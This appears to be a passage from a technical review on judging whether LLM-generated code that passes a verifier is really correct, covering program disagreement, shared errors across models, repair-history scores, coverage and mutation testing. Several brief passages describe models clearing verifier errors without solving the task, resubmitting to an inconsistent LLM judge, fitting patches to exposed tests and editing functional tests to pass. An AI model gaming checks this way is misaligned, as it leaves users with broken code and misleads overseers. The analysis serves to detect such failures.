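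The abstract says the method identifies "about two-thirds of incorrect programs" without false positives. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), explains how this figure was calculated. Each of 16 models wrote ten programs for every HumanEval and MBPP task, and the programs ran on 1,000 inputs per task. Among tasks where at least one program gave a wrong output, the programs disagreed with each other on 66% of them in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP.

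The two-thirds figure is therefore a share of tasks, and a disagreement doesn't show which programs are wrong. "No false positives" means the method raises no alarm when all ten programs are right. If six are right and four are wrong, the alarm is justified, but rejecting the task would discard six correct programs. Valentin and colleagues measured how often errors caused disagreement and didn't test a rule for leaving tasks unanswered.

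When the programs showed no disagreement, 5% of outputs on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP were still wrong, compared with 11% and 30% across all tasks. Full agreement is therefore some evidence that the code is correct, but disagreement is much stronger evidence of an error.

### When every program makes the same mistake

A model that misreads a request may misread it the same way every time. One HumanEval task asks for the even digits between two integers, but its example also fits a request for even integers. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B kept returning even integers, including 10 and 12. Its success rate on the task was zero, yet Ren and colleagues report an uncertainty of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

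Ravuri found the same pattern when GPT-4o attempted HumanEval. At a setting that left roughly 12% of the tasks unanswered, four wrong answers got through, all because the model misread the request. One task was to sort numbers by the sum of their digits, but the request didn't explain how to treat the minus sign of a negative number. After Ravuri added a clarifying sentence to each request, the model solved all four with high agreement.

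Programs written for the same task often share the same error, at least when small models write them. Wei and colleagues had two open-weight models each write six programs for every easy problem in LiveCodeBench, then looked at the problems where at least three programs were wrong. Five or six of the programs shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. A verifier probably makes this worse, because it can easily reject stray programs that crash or fail a basic test but may accept every program that misreads the task in the same way.

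### Programs from different models

To make identical wrong programs less common, Wei and colleagues take half the programs from a second model. When three programs came from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B, the share of cases with five or more identical wrong programs fell to 6%.

They then combined the groups for 12 programs, six from each model, and computed the entropy. This entropy equals the average of the two models' separate entropies plus a term for how much the models differ. If each model makes a different mistake and repeats it six times, both separate entropies are 0, but the combined entropy is 0.69.

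The table shows results on LiveCodeBench when the threshold lets through 5% of wrong answers. The shares of problems left unanswered are calculated from Wei and colleagues' accuracy figures. They report those figures for a 10% setting, but the figures match their other results only at 5%.

| Model and partner | Correct answers accepted, one model | Correct answers accepted, two models | Problems unanswered, one model | Problems unanswered, two models |
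|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% | 76% | 57% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B with Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% | 86% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40% | 60% | 64% | 46% |

The second model helps a lot, but around half of the problems still go unanswered. The benefit also depends on which second model is used. In a separate test of how closely uncertainty tracked correctness, pairing gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, brought no improvement.

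Models from different developers can still share errors. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) describes a "popularity trap", in which different models often settle on the same incorrect solution. The best evidence on code that has passed a verifier comes from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 contest problems, and the researchers kept only the programs that passed three basic tests. About a third of those were still wrong.

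On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on edge cases 72% did. Some of this overlap arises because some inputs are harder than others. When five programs voted, the vote achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible with independent errors, but only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

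These figures somewhat overstate the problem for a disagreement score. Two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, and grouping them by output would then separate them. The score misses the error only when the wrong outputs match. However, Nogueira and colleagues inspected the faults by hand and found that programs with different failure patterns often had the same underlying fault.

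In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested programs that had passed a stricter check. They repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers independently wrote software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Coding agents using 23 models wrote 69 versions across three programming languages, and 48 of them passed all 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or hard to implement.

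Even so, combining programs helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 had no failures. Most errors were therefore not shared by a majority of the programs, so comparing outputs would have exposed them.

It is unclear whether stronger models share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which isn't specific to code, found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. These findings could both be right, because Nogueira and colleagues measured which tests the programs failed, while *Correlated Errors* measured whether models gave the same wrong answer. The *Correlated Errors* result is more worrying for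 a disagreement score.

### Using disagreement after a pass

The simplest way to check a program that has passed a verifier is to generate more programs for the same task, run them through the same verifier, and compare those that pass with the original. Wei and colleagues used this approach in a system that decides when to call a larger model. Two small models write five programs each and revise them against a problem's public tests. The system groups the programs that pass and combines their entropy with the share of programs that passed. If the result is too low, it sends the problem to the larger model. With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the larger model, the system solved 86.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems. The best method using the larger model alone solved 87.7% but required nearly three times as much computation. The larger model had to answer every problem it received, so no problem went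 unanswered.

If only one of ten programs passes, the entropy among passing programs is 0, the same as if all ten had passed and agreed. Including the share that passed in the score distinguishes these cases, which matters because the nine failures are a reason to doubt the program that passed.

A thorough verifier also leaves errors that appear on very few inputs. A program with the average failure rate that Ron and colleagues measured, 387 in a million, has less than a 1% chance of failing on at least one of 20 random inputs, and about a 32% chance with 1,000 inputs. Running a simple function 1,000 times is usually easy, but slow programs would need inputs that target likely mistakes.

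The extra programs are usually the larger expense. In tests with GPT-4o, Valentin and colleagues detected 33% to 40% of the tasks with errors using two programs, about 70% using ten, and 81% to 82% using fifty. Ten programs cost about 2 cents per MBPP task and fifty about 10 cents. *Functional Entropy* found that five extra programs ranked answers almost as well as ten in most settings. In a sensitivity test of Code-MUE, by contrast, AUROC rose from 0.64 with five programs to 0.77 with 25 and 0.78 with 100, while the total time rose from 8 seconds to 22 and then 55. For a coding agent that works for an hour on one patch, even five more attempts would take a lot of extra computation.

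Comparing OpenROAD scripts would mean running each one on a copy of the chip design and checking whether the resulting databases match. The comparison isn't needed to detect a crash, but it could expose a script that runs without errors and resizes the wrong cell, because the databases will differ if the other scripts resize a different cell. It would raise false alarms on tasks with several acceptable layouts, and it would miss the mistake if every script resized the same wrong cell.

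## What the repair history reveals

A repair loop has already produced several programs by the time one passes, so examining them doesn't take the extra computation of writing new programs for comparison. The rejected versions and their verdicts are further evidence about the final program, and keeping them takes almost no effort. The number of attempts is a clue to how hard the task was, and the changes between attempts may show whether the model was correcting the program or only getting it past the verifier.

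### Why the number of attempts matters

In the simplest kind of loop, resampling, the model writes a new program after each rejection without seeing the old one, and the loop stops at the first pass. Attempts at the same task are independent, so a program written on the fifth attempt is as likely to be correct as one written on the first. But the number of attempts helps show how hard the task was. Most easy tasks end after one or two attempts, so the tasks that reach a fifth are mostly hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of the programs that pass are incorrect.

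Suppose there are 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. On an easy task, each attempt has an 80% chance of producing a correct program that passes and a 2% chance of producing a false pass. On a hard task, the chances are 2% and 5%. The verifier rejects everything else, and the model tries again:

| Attempt | Easy tasks remaining | Hard tasks remaining | Correct passes | False passes | Share of passes that are correct |
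|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 820 | 70 | 92% |
| 2 | 180 | 930 | 163 | 50 | 76% |
| 3 | 32 | 865 | 43 | 44 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 804 | 21 | 40 | 34% |
| 5 | 1 | 748 | 16 | 37 | 30% |

After the fifth attempt, the share levels off near 29%, the figure for hard tasks alone. The attempt number would have an AUROC of 0.78 as an uncertainty score for all programs that passed within five attempts.

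For any mix of task types, let *p*ᵢ be the share of tasks of type *i*, *c*ᵢ the chance that an attempt gives a correct pass, and *w*ᵢ the chance that it gives a false pass. The chance of rejection is then *r*ᵢ = 1 − *c*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ, and

P(correct | first pass on attempt *k*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢᵏ⁻¹*c*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢᵏ⁻¹(*c*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ)

The factor *r*ᵢᵏ⁻¹ gives more weight to tasks on which the verifier usually rejects the program. If every task had the same rates, this factor would cancel and the attempt number would carry no information.

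More attempts don't always mean more doubt, because some tasks have better tests than others. Suppose the model writes a correct program half the time on every task. Half of the tasks have weak tests that accept 90% of wrong programs, and the other half have strong tests that accept 2%. Then 68% of first-attempt passes are correct, compared with 91% of second-attempt passes, because a task that has already produced a rejection probably has strong tests. Finding out which effect is stronger for a given verifier requires data.

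### Measurements on resampled programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 on their HumanEval programs, which came from models that are now old. They put each model's 200 programs for a task in random order, took the first one to pass the original tests, and repeated this 1,000 times. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. Each model solved most tasks either nearly always or rarely, so the late passes came mainly from the hard tasks. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

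This explains why so few attempts were worthwhile in the experiment that penalized false passes. With a reward of 1 for a correct program and a penalty of 4 for a false pass, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama comparison. Another attempt raises the expected reward only if a pass on that attempt would be correct with a probability above *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the penalty. For a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%, which late passes seldom reach.

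An appendix to the paper describes Llama 3.1 8B's performance using two types of task. Llama solves easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, on 87% of attempts, and hard tasks on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the formula above implies that a program that passes is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 38% on the fifth. The invented example is therefore close to what a real model did on HumanEval.

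More recent evidence suggests a weaker effect on larger tasks. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues grouped tasks by how often Qwen3.5-9B's patches passed, the share of passing patches that were wrong ranged from 19% to 36% across groups. Even if the highest rate belonged to the hardest tasks, their odds of a false pass would be only 2.4 times those of the group with the lowest rate. In the two-type model of Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, the odds rise more than eightfold between the first attempt and the fifth.

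The OpenROAD results suggest a link between attempts and failures but don't establish one. Jayasuriya and colleagues ran their pipeline on six combinations of chip design and manufacturing technology. The combination that needed the most language-model calls per task (3.0) had the lowest success rate (81.5%), while the one that needed the fewest (1.04) tied for the highest (94.4%). The other four follow no clear order, and the designs differ in many other ways.

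### When the model sees the feedback

In a repair loop, the model receives its rejected program and the verifier's error report, so the attempts are no longer independent. If the report identifies a real fault, the next program can be more likely to be correct than the last. A pass on the second attempt may then deserve more trust than it would after resampling.

When a model repairs a rejected program, it usually keeps most of the old code, including any faults that the verifier can't detect. Suppose the verifier rejects 100 programs. All of them have a fault it can detect, and 30 also have a fault it can't. If the model repairs only the faults that the verifier reports, all 100 programs eventually pass, and 30 of the passes are false. More rounds of the same feedback won't help, because none of it concerns the remaining faults.

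The model can also clear a verifier's error without solving the problem. If a structural verifier flags a call to an undocumented method, deleting the call clears the error, but the script may no longer carry out the task. This may be why, in the study that Wu and colleagues describe, false passes became more common when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o revised their patches against generated tests.

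Repeated submissions can get a wrong program past a verifier that gives inconsistent verdicts. If a language model acting as judge accepts a certain wrong program 20% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, five submissions of nearly the same program have a 67% chance of at least one pass. This could affect the fourth layer of the OpenROAD verifier, where a script may go back to the judge several times with small changes. If the judge rejected a script three times and then accepted a lightly reworded version, that history is a reason to doubt even a clean pass.

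Some models gain more from feedback than others. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark in which models write classical algorithms together with proofs, compared repair with resampling for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Each run generated the same total number of programs, either as separate attempts or in chains of up to 15 repair rounds. Repair did not clearly beat resampling and often did worse. A Gemini model, by contrast, kept improving as the number of repair rounds grew. These pass rates don't show how many of the passes were false, but they suggest that any threshold on the number of rounds should be set separately for each model.

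### Repairs that block an attack and break the program

In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) recorded what happened in each round of repair. The programs were web applications for managing university courses, which ChatGPT had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. They contained known vulnerabilities, such as one that let a student edit another student's post.

In each round, a model wrote a report on a vulnerability and then a patch. Functional tests checked that the application still worked, and exploit tests tried to carry out the attack. A repair succeeded only if the application passed all its functional tests and every attack failed. Otherwise the loop continued, up to a limit of four rounds. The model sometimes worked on a whole project, sometimes on one of its five requirements, and sometimes on a single vulnerability in known files:

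| What the model repaired | Succeeded in round 1 | Succeeded in rounds 2 to 4 | Did not succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project (ChatGPT-5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One requirement (ChatGPT-5) | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| One vulnerability (ChatGPT-5) | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| One vulnerability (GLM-5) | 18 | 2 | 0 |

A verifier that checks only the reported fault can pass a patch that breaks the application, because an application that no longer works is hard to attack. In 12 of the 15 single-requirement cases, the first patch stopped every attack in the exploit tests, but three of those 12 patches broke some or all of the application's normal functions. If the exploit tests had been the only verifier, a quarter of the first-round passes would have been false.

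Progress over the first three rounds was a poor guide to the outcome. Four requirements still had failures after those rounds. Only one of them had improved on its functional tests, from passing none to passing about two-thirds, and it improved no further. Two others had passed half of theirs since the first round, and both succeeded in the fourth. Four cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to test any rule that treats a lack of progress as a bad sign.

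We can't tell from Cheng's data whether patches that passed in later rounds are wrong more often than those that passed early, because the same tests ended the repair loop and determined final success. For single vulnerabilities, the prompt included the exploit test, so the model could have fitted its patch to that test. Answering the question would require rechecking the patches with hidden tests and grouping the results by the round in which each patch passed.

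The fourth round also included an option to edit the functional tests. Cheng classed any pass obtained this way as "drift" rather than success. In any repair history, a change to the tests is a much stronger warning sign than an extra round or two.

### Progress as a proof checker counts it

In *VeruSteer*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the progress of repairs to Rust programs more finely than a verdict such as "failed" or "failed at layer 3" allows. They used the proof checker Verus, which reports after each round how many proof obligations it has verified and how many errors remain. A proof obligation is a statement that Verus has to prove, for instance that an addition can't produce a number too large to store.

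Verus often reports several kinds of error at once, and existing repair tools use a fixed priority list to choose which to tackle. To find out whether other choices would have worked better, Jiang and colleagues tried repairing each reported kind of error at every stage, for up to five rounds. This produced 3,224 trees of alternative repair histories, covering 684 tasks.

One of the programs adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The standard priority list put a possible overflow first, and the repair stayed at five verified obligations and one error for all five rounds. Another repair history started with the loop invariant, a statement that must remain true each time the loop runs, and reached a complete proof in five rounds. The count of verified obligations would have been misleading here, because at one stage a repair that raised it to six led only to failures, while an alternative with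 five led to the proof.

The length of a history also depends on the repair tool's choices. Under the standard order, the tool had a choice to make in 718 of the trees. In 39 of these, another order produced a verified program where the standard one failed, and in 28 more, both succeeded but the other took fewer rounds. A program may therefore have a long history because the tool made a poor choice early, even if neither the task nor the program was unusually difficult.

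Jiang and colleagues then trained a model to choose the next error to repair from the current program, the verifier's messages and the earlier choices. The test set included 11 trees from one repair tool in which the standard order failed but some other order succeeded. The trained model found a successful order in 9 of them when given the last five states, but in only 5 when given just the current one. A simpler model that averaged the same five states, and so lost their sequence, succeeded in 4. If this holds more widely, a score based on totals or averages loses useful information, but 11 trees is a very small sample. Across all 1,270 test trees, the trained model raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194.

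This model predicts whether a repair will end in a pass, not whether the program that passes is correct. A failed proof is also weak evidence against a program, because the program may only lack the annotations that Verus needs. A long search may only mean that the proof was hard to find.

### The OpenROAD history score

Jayasuriya and colleagues introduced the history part of their score to capture "instability in the repair process". Let *ℓ*₀, …, *ℓ*ₙ be the verdicts on the successive scripts *x*₀, …, *x*ₙ, where *n* is the number of rewrites. A verdict of 0 is a full pass, and verdicts 1 to 4 mean that the script failed on syntax, order of acquisition, method calls or meaning. The score has three terms, and higher values mean more uncertainty:

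- **Convergence** compares the first verdict with the last: max(0, 1 − (*ℓ*₀ − *ℓ*ₙ) / max(*ℓ*₀, 1)).
- **Stagnation** is the average similarity between each script and the next: (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁). *J* is presumably the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens that two scripts share divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Repair ineffectiveness** is the share of repairs after which the verdict number did not fall: |{*t* ∈ *R* : *ℓ*ₜ ≥ *ℓ*ₜ₋₁}| / |*R*|, where *R* is the set of repairs.

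The history score is a weighted sum of the three. The paper doesn't give the weights.

The convergence formula gives the best possible repair history the worst score. If a script passes at once, *ℓ*₀ and *ℓ*ₙ are both 0, and the formula gives 1 − 0/1 = 1. If a script fails first and later passes fully, *ℓ*ₙ is 0 and the formula gives 1 − *ℓ*₀/*ℓ*₀ = 0, however many rounds it took. Among scripts with a full pass, the term therefore only adds uncertainty to those that needed no repair.

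The formula can also give values outside its intended range. The controller may accept a script that still has minor issues, possibly including one whose last verdict is 4. If such a script began with a syntax error, its convergence is 1 − (1 − 4)/1 = 4, even though it passed three more layers than at the start.

The other two terms are undefined for a script that passes at once, because both would require dividing by zero. If undefined terms count as 0 and the three weights are equal, that script scores 1/3, or 0.33. A script that needed two repairs, with verdicts 1, 3, 0 and an average similarity of 0.3, has a convergence of 0 and an ineffectiveness of 1/2. It scores (0 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.27, so it looks safer than the script that needed no repairs.

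That ineffectiveness of 1/2 is a mistake. Moving from verdict 1 to verdict 3 means that the script now parses and obtains its objects in the right order, but the formula scores the repair as ineffective because the verdict number rose. The formula gives an ineffectiveness of 3/4 to a script that advances one layer at a time, with verdicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, and an ineffectiveness of 0 to a script that gets worse each time until the last repair, with verdicts 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

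Stagnation conflicts with the way the pipeline works, because high similarity is a bad sign only when the repair failed. The controller gives the model hints about the fault so that it can correct one part of the script and leave the rest alone. A successful one-line correction leaves the script almost unchanged, and with a similarity of 0.95 and verdicts 4, 0, it would score 0.32. A complete rewrite with a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.07, although it is more likely to introduce new faults.

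A script that never went through repair can't have had an unstable repair process. One could still justify some distrust of immediate passes because the verifier may be lax, as in the example with weak tests, but Jayasuriya and colleagues don't make that argument.

The effect of these faults on the published results is unclear, because the experiment code may have handled immediate passes separately and the reported gain in precision is for the whole uncertainty score. If the code followed the printed formulas, it gave the worst convergence value to immediate passes, which would be nearly every passing script on the design that averaged 1.04 model calls per task.

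### A revised history score

Most of the faults come from using the verdict numbers as if they ran from good to bad. The remedy is to replace each verdict with a distance *d*, the number of layers the script still has to pass. A syntax failure has a distance of 4, a failure on order of acquisition 3, on method calls 2 and on meaning 1, and a full pass has a distance of 0. A better history score could then use four terms:

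- **Remaining distance:** *d*ₙ/4, which is 0 for a full pass and 0.25 for a script accepted with a verdict of 4.
- **Ineffectiveness:** the share of repairs that did not reduce the distance, or 0 if there were no repairs.
- **Stagnation:** the average similarity across the ineffective repairs only, or 0 if there were none.
- **Effort:** the number of repairs divided by the maximum allowed.

The table compares the two scores for histories that end in a full pass. It assumes equal weights, a similarity of 0.3 for every rewrite, and a maximum of four repairs:

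| Verdicts | Score as printed | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4, 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The revised order looks more sensible, but nobody has tested whether it predicts which scripts fail. The results from Verus and the web applications give reason to doubt that progress through the layers will be a strong signal. The effort term alone is the obvious baseline, and the other terms are worth keeping only if they improve on it.

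After the controller rebuilds the graph and restarts, a script that fails at an early layer doesn't necessarily mean the repair has gone backwards. Ineffectiveness and stagnation should therefore be measured only between scripts for the same graph, while effort should include every rewrite.

The OpenROAD verdict also records only one failed layer per round. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), which concerns safety-critical software, uses a 12-phase pipeline and logs every phase that failed in each round. An entry might show that an initial check and the proof checkers Dafny and Isabelle all failed in round one, and that Dafny failed again in round two. A score based on such a log could detect a repair that fixed one fault and introduced another. None of the study's 15 runs passed everything at the first attempt, but all eventually did.

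A score based on repair history can distinguish repairs only if their histories differ, and the best models' histories may be too short to differ much. *CIR+CVN* (2026) tested repairs to five known concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another. Frontier models needed an average of 1.0 to 1.4 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed each bug in a single round, so the number of rounds couldn't distinguish its repairs from one another.

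### Scoring a history by its worst steps

Averages can hide a brief but serious problem in a long history. In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) proposed a score that focuses on the worst steps instead. They designed it for conversations in which an AI agent helps a customer and can use tools such as a booking database. Jayasuriya and colleagues cite *TRACER* when they introduce their own score, and the two papers share an author.

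The method first gives each step up to four warning values:

- how improbable the model found the words it wrote, leaving out numbers, common function words and highly predictable tokens;
- how closely the agent's message repeats one of its recent messages, in both meaning and wording;
- how far the result of a tool call differs in meaning from the agent's action;
- how far the user's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message.

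The risk of the step is the largest of these values, after weighting. The score for the whole conversation is

(1 − *w*) × (average risk of the worst steps) + *w* × (highest risk of any step)

where the worst steps are a fixed fraction of the total and *w* is between 0 and 1.

Suppose two conversations have 20 steps each. In the first, 18 steps have a risk of 0.1, one has 0.7 and one has 0.9. In the second, every step has a risk of 0.2. The plain averages are 0.17 and 0.20, so the conversation with two high-risk steps looks slightly safer. If the worst steps are defined as the riskiest tenth and *w* is 0.5, the scores are 0.85 and 0.20.

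Tayebati and colleagues tested the method on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Across nine settings (three models on each of the three businesses), AUROC for predicting failed tasks ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 and averaged 0.73. The best of the four earlier methods in each setting averaged 0.61. The airline set has only 50 tasks. If half of them fail, an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so individual results are much less reliable than the overall pattern.

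Of the methods tested for combining the warning values, taking the largest did best in all nine settings, with a mean AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.70 for adding them up. Nearly half of that small advantage came from one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash on airline tasks. The comparison tested how to combine the values, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from concentrating on the worst steps.

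The score often gave an early warning. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the conversation in 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed tasks in the other two businesses. These percentages cover only failed tasks, so they don't show how many successful conversations would also have set off the alarm.

The method may carry over poorly to code repair. In a customer-service conversation, a mistake such as cancelling the wrong booking can spoil the result whatever happens next. In a repair loop, each script replaces the one before it, so a bad draft does no harm if the next draft contains none of its faults. A score for code should therefore give more weight to problems that could have survived into the final program, such as a line the model wrote during a high-uncertainty round and never changed.

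Some of the signals would also need replacements. A repair loop has no customer whose replies could show a misunderstanding. The closest equivalent to the gap between a tool call and its result is the gap between the error the verifier reports and the model's next edit. If the verifier flags one method call and the model changes an unrelated part of the script, the model may have misidentified the fault. None of the three terms in the OpenROAD history score measures this, although the verifier's report identifies the faulty part of the script.

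Short histories give the method little data. If the worst steps are the top tenth, a history of fewer than 20 steps has only one worst step, and the score is just the highest risk. The method is therefore better suited to a coding agent that reads files, edits them and runs tests over dozens of steps than to a script that passes after one or two rewrites. Even for such an agent, the AUROC from τ²-bench conversations would be an optimistic guide, because those conversations include obvious failures that a verifier would already have removed from a set of passed programs.

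## How much of the program was checked

A faulty script with no suspicious method names can pass on the first attempt because the verifier never examined the faulty part. The checked share is the proportion of a program that the verifier was able to examine. A pass should count for less when this share is small.

A check can be incomplete in three ways. The verifier may skip some of the code. A test suite may run all of the code on too few inputs. A proof may cover every input but check the program against a requirement that leaves out something the user wanted. The OpenROAD score measures only skipped code.

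### Method calls that nothing checked

To check a method call, a verifier needs the object's type and a list of that type's methods. Python scripts rarely declare types, so the OpenROAD verifier infers them by following values through the script. If a method is known to return a net, the verifier can check later calls on the returned object against the list of methods for nets.

Jayasuriya and colleagues count a call as checked if the object's type is "well-covered" and the method is on the list of known methods for that type. The uncertainty is the share of calls that fail this test:

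*u* = (unchecked calls) / (all calls)

The ten-call script from earlier has one unknown method. Suppose two of its other calls are on objects whose type the verifier couldn't infer. Three of the ten calls are then unchecked, so the uncertainty is 0.3. The unknown method also raises the code-level score. Jayasuriya and colleagues don't define when a type counts as well covered, and a stricter definition would raise the score of many scripts.

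One missing return type can have a large effect on the score, because the verifier can't check any later call that depends on it. In a chain of ten calls, each made on the object the previous call returned, the verifier's lists may lack the return type of the third call. The verifier then can't check the remaining seven, so the script scores 0.7. A script with one invented method and nine checked calls scores 0.1, although it will almost certainly crash. The score therefore depends heavily on where the gaps in the lists fall.

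Like the ratio in the code-level score, the share doesn't show how many calls are in doubt. A 40-call script with six unchecked calls scores 0.15, half as much as the ten-call script with three, although it has twice as many calls where an error could have gone unnoticed.

The score may still carry some information, because a wrong call is more likely to survive if nothing has checked it. The types with the sparsest lists may also have the least documentation, which would make the model more likely to misuse them. But Jayasuriya and colleagues didn't test this part separately either.

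Partly typed programs have the same problem. In TypeScript, the type checker accepts every operation on a value of type `any`, and values computed from it usually go unchecked too. Passing the type check is therefore much weaker evidence that a program is correct when half of its expressions are `any` than when all its types are declared. TypeScript programmers can turn on a setting that rejects some undeclared types, and then add the missing declarations. For OpenROAD scripts, someone would have to add the missing entries to the verifier's lists, which would improve the checking of every later script that uses the same objects.

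### Line coverage and planted faults

Line coverage, the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run, is the usual measure of how much of the program the tests checked. Branch coverage, a stricter measure, is based on whether the tests have taken each decision both ways. Neither measure shows whether the tests would detect a fault in the code they run.

Suppose a museum admits people free from the age of 65, and a model writes this function:

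```python
def free_entry(age):
    if age > 65:
        return True
    return False
```

Tests for ages 30 and 80 run every line and both branches, and they pass. But the function wrongly charges a visitor aged exactly 65.

Mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change called a mutation, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that they catch. Here, swapping `True` for `False` makes the test for age 80 fail. Changing `>` to `>=` makes no test fail, which shows that the suite needs a test at 65. (In this case the mutant happens to be the correct program.)

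Some mutants behave like the original on every input. For example, if a loop counts up one at a time and stops when the counter equals 10, changing the condition to "10 or more" makes no difference. No test can catch such a mutant, and no general method can identify all of them, so a mutation score below 100% doesn't always mean that tests are missing.

Two 2014 studies of Java projects examined how well these measures work. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made 31,000 test suites by randomly choosing tests from five large projects. Suites with higher coverage usually caught more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was much weaker. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero, where 1 is a perfect correlation.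 For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type.

Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how many mutants the suites caught, not how many real faults. They also treated every mutant that a project's full test suite missed as harmless. In one project, these made up as much as 35% of the mutants.

*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five projects. Test suites that caught more mutants were also more likely to catch the real faults, even after allowing for coverage. But for 27% of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault caught no mutants that the other tests had missed.

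*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found that fewer than one mutant in ten was strongly coupled to a real fault, judging by how many tests failed and why. Standard tools make mutants by fixed rules, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that these rules often miss the variety of real faults, and that researchers have begun using language models to write mutants instead.

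Recent work on AI-written tests confirms that line coverage misses much of what tests check. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), a language model wrote tests aimed at particular mutants. Of the tests that caught a mutant no other test had caught, 49% added no line coverage, so keeping only tests that add coverage would have discarded them. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern, since tests aimed at mutants exposed bad patches in many more tasks than tests aimed at unrun lines did.

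### Tests written from faulty code

The largest recent study gives a more favourable result for coverage, with an important exception. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a faulty version and a corrected one. A suite counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

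When the models wrote their tests from the corrected code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more faults. Across models, the correlation with fault detection was 0.86 for both branch coverage and mutation score. These measures could therefore help someone choose which model should write the tests.

An uncertainty score has the harder task of comparing programs tested by the same model. Zhao and colleagues drew random sets of 100 methods for each model and compared the average coverage in each set with the share of faults detected. The correlations were typically below 0.2. Since the sets were random, the correlations for individual methods should be similar. If a model's tests ran 95% of one method and 80% of another, the difference is therefore only weak evidence about which suite would catch a fault.

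The exception is tests that the models wrote from the faulty code, for which coverage was a weak guide even for comparing models. One of the faulty methods compares pieces of text, and it wrongly treated "abc" as different from the same three letters stored in another kind of text object. A model given this code wrote a test asserting that the two were different, but when given the corrected code it wrote a test asserting that they were equal. The test written from the faulty code runs the faulty line and passes because of the fault.

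Mutation testing doesn't help here, because it starts from tests that pass on the unaltered program, which excludes any test that exposes a fault in it. If a coding agent writes the museum function and then reads it to write the missing test at age 65, the agent may well assert that the visitor should pay. The suite would then have full coverage and a perfect mutation score, but the function would still be wrong.

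### What a run of passes can prove

Under strict conditions, the number of tests alone gives a limit on how often a program fails. Let *p* be the share of inputs in real use on which it fails. If each test is an independent random draw from real use, the program passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

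| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

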